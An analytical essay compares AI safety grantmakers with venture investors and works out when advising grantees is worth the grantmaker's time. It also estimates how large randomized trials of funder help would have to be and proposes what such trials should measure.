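Alignment funders differ from investors in ways that change how much good their help is likely to do, though people in AI safety often compare the two. 80,000 Hours describes grantmakers as the nonprofit world's venture capitalists, and says the best of both use their experience to improve plans and make connections.

### How alignment funders differ from investors

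Grantmakers lack an investor's financial motive to give good advice, which lowers the expected benefit of their involvement. But a funder without shares has no reason to push for a quick sale or for terms that enrich it at the organization's expense. Coefficient Giving is looking for founders who care more about solving big problems than about profit. If it finds them, founder and funder will want much the same thing, and overriding people does the most harm under those conditions in Aghion and Tirole's model.

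A funder's advice about research is less reliable than an investor's advice about business, because it is harder to tell whether it was right. A start-up that takes bad advice on pricing may see its sales fall within months. Coefficient Giving warns founders of AI safety organizations that they will have "limited feedback loops" and that experts in the field disagree on fundamental assumptions. A grantmaker who recommends the wrong experiment may likewise never find out, and may recommend it to the next grantee too. Still, an outside opinion may be more useful to these organizations than to a start-up, because they have no customers to correct them. Advice about management has less of this problem, because a director can see within a year whether a new hire has worked out.

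Alignment researchers also have fewer funders to choose from, so they are more likely to follow a funder's advice, good or bad. Introductions to other donors are more valuable for the same reason, but the new donors may run short of money when the old one does. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both depend heavily on the value of AI investments. Chen also asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose a drastic share of their value or revenue, such as 80%, within two years. One person who replied passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher.

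Each grantmaker at an alignment funder has more money and more organizations to look after than a venture capital investor does. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gornall 2019) reports that the average venture capital firm has five senior investors and makes four investments a year, so each investor adds less than one company a year. Investors spend 18 hours of a 55-hour week working with their companies. If an investor stays involved with each company for five years, they have about four companies at a time and 4.5 hours a week for each. A grantmaker with ten grantees can offer each about 80 minutes a week, on a generous estimate.

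Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A useful suggestion is more valuable when the grant is large, since a 5% improvement achieves more in a $10 million project than in a $1 million one. But a grantmaker who knows each organization less well will probably have fewer useful suggestions.

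Many grantmakers know less about a grantee's research than the grantee does. Hazell writes that the job suits people who prefer breadth to depth, and that grantmakers have to defer to others a fair amount. This gap makes their advice on research methods less valuable and makes it riskier for them to steer the research. But they often know more than their grantees about the rest of the field, which helps them make introductions and spot duplicated work.

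### Which evidence transfers

Most investors mentor their companies. In the survey that Gornall describes, 87% said they gave strategic guidance and 65% gave operational guidance. But the evidence on whether mentoring helps comes mainly from the trials of advice and training.

The finding that some advisers are much better than others should transfer fairly well, because AI safety organizations also have to set goals and manage people. The finding that capacity building leads nonprofits to plan more and apply for more grants should also transfer fairly well, although that trial didn't show that their services improved. Training founders to test their ideas is closer to research, but its benefits depended on cheap, quick tests and on teachers who had no control over the founders' money. There is no experimental evidence on advice about which alignment problem to study.

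The evidence on making introductions carries over better. Start-ups had more trouble raising money after losing a director, and alignment donors probably rely on trusted contacts even more than investors do, because they have no sales figures to judge by. An introduction to a donor may also do more good in AI safety than in venture capital. Coefficient has more money than its staff have time to give away, so an introduction can bring in money that would otherwise be spent later, instead of taking it from another organization. Introductions to job candidates are less likely to have this advantage, because experienced people are scarce and usually have to leave other useful work to take a new job.

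However, some of an investor's connections have no equivalent in alignment funding. In the survey, 69% of investors introduced companies to customers. The closest thing an alignment lab has to a customer is an AI company or government agency that might adopt its methods, and nobody has measured whether introductions to them lead to adoption. Raising money can also help a lab do better research, but doesn't guarantee it.

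Evidence from research agencies is a better guide to steering than evidence from investors. The study of founder replacement concerns investors who could remove a chief executive and usually had financial results to judge that person by, while most grantmakers have neither. The Air Force study is more relevant because the Air Force, like grantmakers, paid for projects without owning a share of the companies. Its lesson that asking for a specific product tends to work badly probably applies at least as strongly to alignment, where funders know less about what the solution will look like. The evidence from ARPA-E on stopping weak projects transfers only to research that gives clear results early.

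There is no comparative evidence on the most ambitious kind of steering, in which a funder designs an organization and recruits its founder. Muehlhauser reports "strong success with this so far" but doesn't compare the new organizations with what their founders would otherwise have done.

### When help is worth a grantmaker's time

Even useful help can be a mistake if it leaves a grantmaker too little time to make grants. Suppose a grantmaker who worked only on grants could direct $30 million a year, but spends a third of the year helping grantees and so directs only $20 million. The help is worthwhile if it adds more to the results of the $20 million than the other $10 million would have achieved.

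Let h be the share of time that goes to helping, and let m be the value of a dollar of forgone grants, compared with an average dollar of the grants that remain. Help pays when it raises the output of the remaining grants by more than:

hm / (1 − h)

| Share of time spent helping (h) | Forgone grants as good as the average (m = 1) | Half as good (m = 0.5) | A fifth as good (m = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
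| One tenth | 11% | 6% | 2% |
| One third | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| One half | 100% | 50% | 20% |

A third is a reasonable starting point for h, since investors spend about that share of their week with their companies. Hazell also spent a third of the time on work other than grantmaking, but that included internal tasks. If only half of it went to helping grantees, Hazell spent a sixth of the time on help and two thirds on grants. Hazell could then have made 25% more grants by spending the help time on grantmaking instead, so the threshold would be 25% when m = 1 and 5% when m = 0.2.

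The value of m matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. Muehlhauser argues that good grants go unmade for lack of staff, and that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were "plausibly" good enough get turned down or wait too long. But proposals that only just qualify are worth less than the average grant, which suggests that m is below 1. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that the team was short of grantmakers but was somewhat surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-fund projects it was missing. That would make m lower still, at least for unsolicited applications. It may be higher for projects that the grantmaker would have created.

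A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, questioned whether grantmakers' time was the real limit and named five organizations that could each make good use of another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that such organizations might want money from other funders, might not clear Coefficient's bar, or might be waiting for staff to review them. An hour spent advising one organization keeps another from getting money only in the last case. If Coefficient could safely make some of these grants with less investigation, it could free up time for advice without making fewer grants.

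Forgone grants may also only be delayed. Suppose the missing $10 million funds equally good work a year later, and the delay reduces the work's value by a tenth. The loss is then $1 million, so help has to raise the output of the other $20 million by only 5%, even with m = 1. This estimate holds only if the funder has more staff next year. Otherwise, the delayed grants will displace others and the backlog will remain. The loss is also larger if AI is advancing so quickly that the research will soon come too late.

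If the grantmaker also advises organizations that are spending another $20 million from earlier grants, the benefit is spread over $40 million and the threshold halves. Working with grantees can also improve later choices, because the grantmaker learns which teams respond well to bad results. If that made the remaining $20 million of grants 5% more valuable, it would provide half of the 10% needed when m = 0.2. But in the study of busy venture capitalists, distracted investors chose worse companies. The calculation should also include grantees' time, since a director who spends a day preparing for a call can't spend it on research.

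These thresholds apply to a whole year of help, but some hours are much more useful than others. If a grantmaker could move $30 million in 1,800 working hours, each hour is worth about $17,000 in grants, or $3,300 when m = 0.2. An hour spent finding a lab a good research manager is probably worth far more than that, but the tenth routine call of the year may not be.

### How large a trial would have to be

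A funder could find out how much its help achieves by offering it to some grantees at random. Let p be the success rate without help and q the rate with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many grantees in each group:

7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 353 organizations in each group (7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01). AI safety doesn't have that many. A September 2025 list had just over 100 active organizations, and although it missed some, it also included company and government teams that don't need grants. Even detecting a rise from 30% to 50% would take about 91 in each group, which is probably more than would agree to take part.

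Grading research on a scale would help, because a scale also records improvements that don't turn a failure into a success. If the grades follow a bell curve, detecting the same improvement from 30% to 40% takes about 214 grantees in each group. If experts also grade everyone's earlier work, and those grades predict the later ones fairly well (a correlation of 0.6), the number falls to about 137.

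A trial with individual researchers could reach that size. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid 327 grants in 16 months. At that rate, a fund could recruit 274 people in a little over a year if nearly everyone agreed to take part. The results would apply less to organizations, since a researcher working alone has no board to recruit and nobody to manage. The trial would be most useful for testing advice on research itself, where the existing evidence is weakest.

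Funders could also pool their grantees in one study. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) calls for a mix of experiments, natural experiments and studies of whole funding systems, and quotes a review that urged funders to "work together on comparative analysis." Each funder could hold a lottery among its own grantees, provided all the funders graded the research the same way and after the same length of time. Grantees would be compared only with others of the same funder, so differences in how funders choose grantees wouldn't distort the result.

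Shared platforms would make this easier. Lightcone Commons already collects applications for several donors. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announces another platform, which can connect funders with reviewers and run separate rounds for funders with their own preferences. If its first round goes well, its builders aim to distribute about $1 million a month.

### Tests that funders could run

A lottery for extra help is the easiest to justify, because nobody loses a grant or the contact they would normally have. A funder could ask new grantees whether they would like ten hours with an experienced research manager, then draw lots among those who say yes. It's important to ask first, because many participants in the nonprofit trial reported getting no individual advice. If a third of the people in a trial don't use the help, the average effect shrinks by a third and the trial needs 2.25 times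 as many people to detect it.

The funder could hold a separate lottery among the same people for introductions, which would test introductions and mentoring at once. It could also randomly assign each grantee an adviser who is either their own grantmaker or an outsider with no say in renewals. That would show whether a funder's control over money makes its advice more or less useful.

A funder that doesn't want to withhold help from any grantee could randomly assign its grantmakers to grantees within each specialty. This would show how much advisers differ, as the retreat in Mysore did, but not whether advice is better than no advice.

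Another opportunity is Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a 2026 call that offered grants, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Applicants could ask for any combination of the three. People who want a desk probably differ from those who only want money, so comparing the two groups would show little. But if a hub had more good applicants than desks, a lottery for the desks would separate the effect of working near other researchers from the effect of money, which Start-Up Chile could not do because it always provided an office and money together.

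Incubators that keep their admission scores could compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff. This changes nothing for the applicants, but it needs several times as many of them as a lottery does, because only those near the cutoff are informative. Catalyze introduced only eleven organizations after its pilot, so one incubator would need many rounds. A lottery among borderline applicants would give clearer results and be just as fair, because their scores hardly differ.

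Funders already have some data from grantmakers who left. Hazell left Coefficient in early 2026 after two and a half years. If Hazell's help mattered, the grantees Hazell advised should have done worse afterwards than similar grantees whose adviser stayed. The study of directors' deaths relies on the same logic. If six grantmakers with ten grantees each leave in a year, there are 60 grantees to study, although those who shared an adviser aren't fully independent cases.

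But resignations are less random than deaths. Grantmakers may leave because their projects are going badly, and they may take their contacts with them. Hazell went to Astralis, so some of Hazell's former grantees may have gained a contact at a second funder. Parental leave would be a better natural experiment, because its timing has little to do with how grantees are doing and the grantmaker usually doesn't move to another funder.

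### What to measure

The main outcome should be the quality of the research two or three years later. Experts could grade papers, software and unpublished results without knowing which teams had received help, and should give credit for useful negative results. Other useful measures are when and why teams dropped projects, whether other researchers could repeat their findings, and whether AI companies or governments used their methods. Grantees' opinions of the help are worth collecting but should not replace these measures.

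The trial should also track each organization's largest source of income, in case the funder's help improves its research but makes it more dependent. Someone other than the funder should publish the plan before the trial starts and collect the data, so that nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards.

Variety is harder to measure because it is a property of a group of projects. Labeling projects by theme, as Garg did with fellowship projects, would be an easy first check. A better measure would be to ask experts which assumptions must hold for each project to be useful, then count how many projects rely on each assumption.

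A trial that gives advice to only half of its grantees could miss a loss of variety, because advised grantees may pass the advice on to the others. Assigning advisers at random would partly avoid this. If projects with the same adviser became more alike over two years, and projects with different advisers didn't, the advice would be the likely cause. Funders should agree in advance to measure variety this way, because the average grade could improve while the chance that any project solves the problem falls, as in the example of the ten projects.
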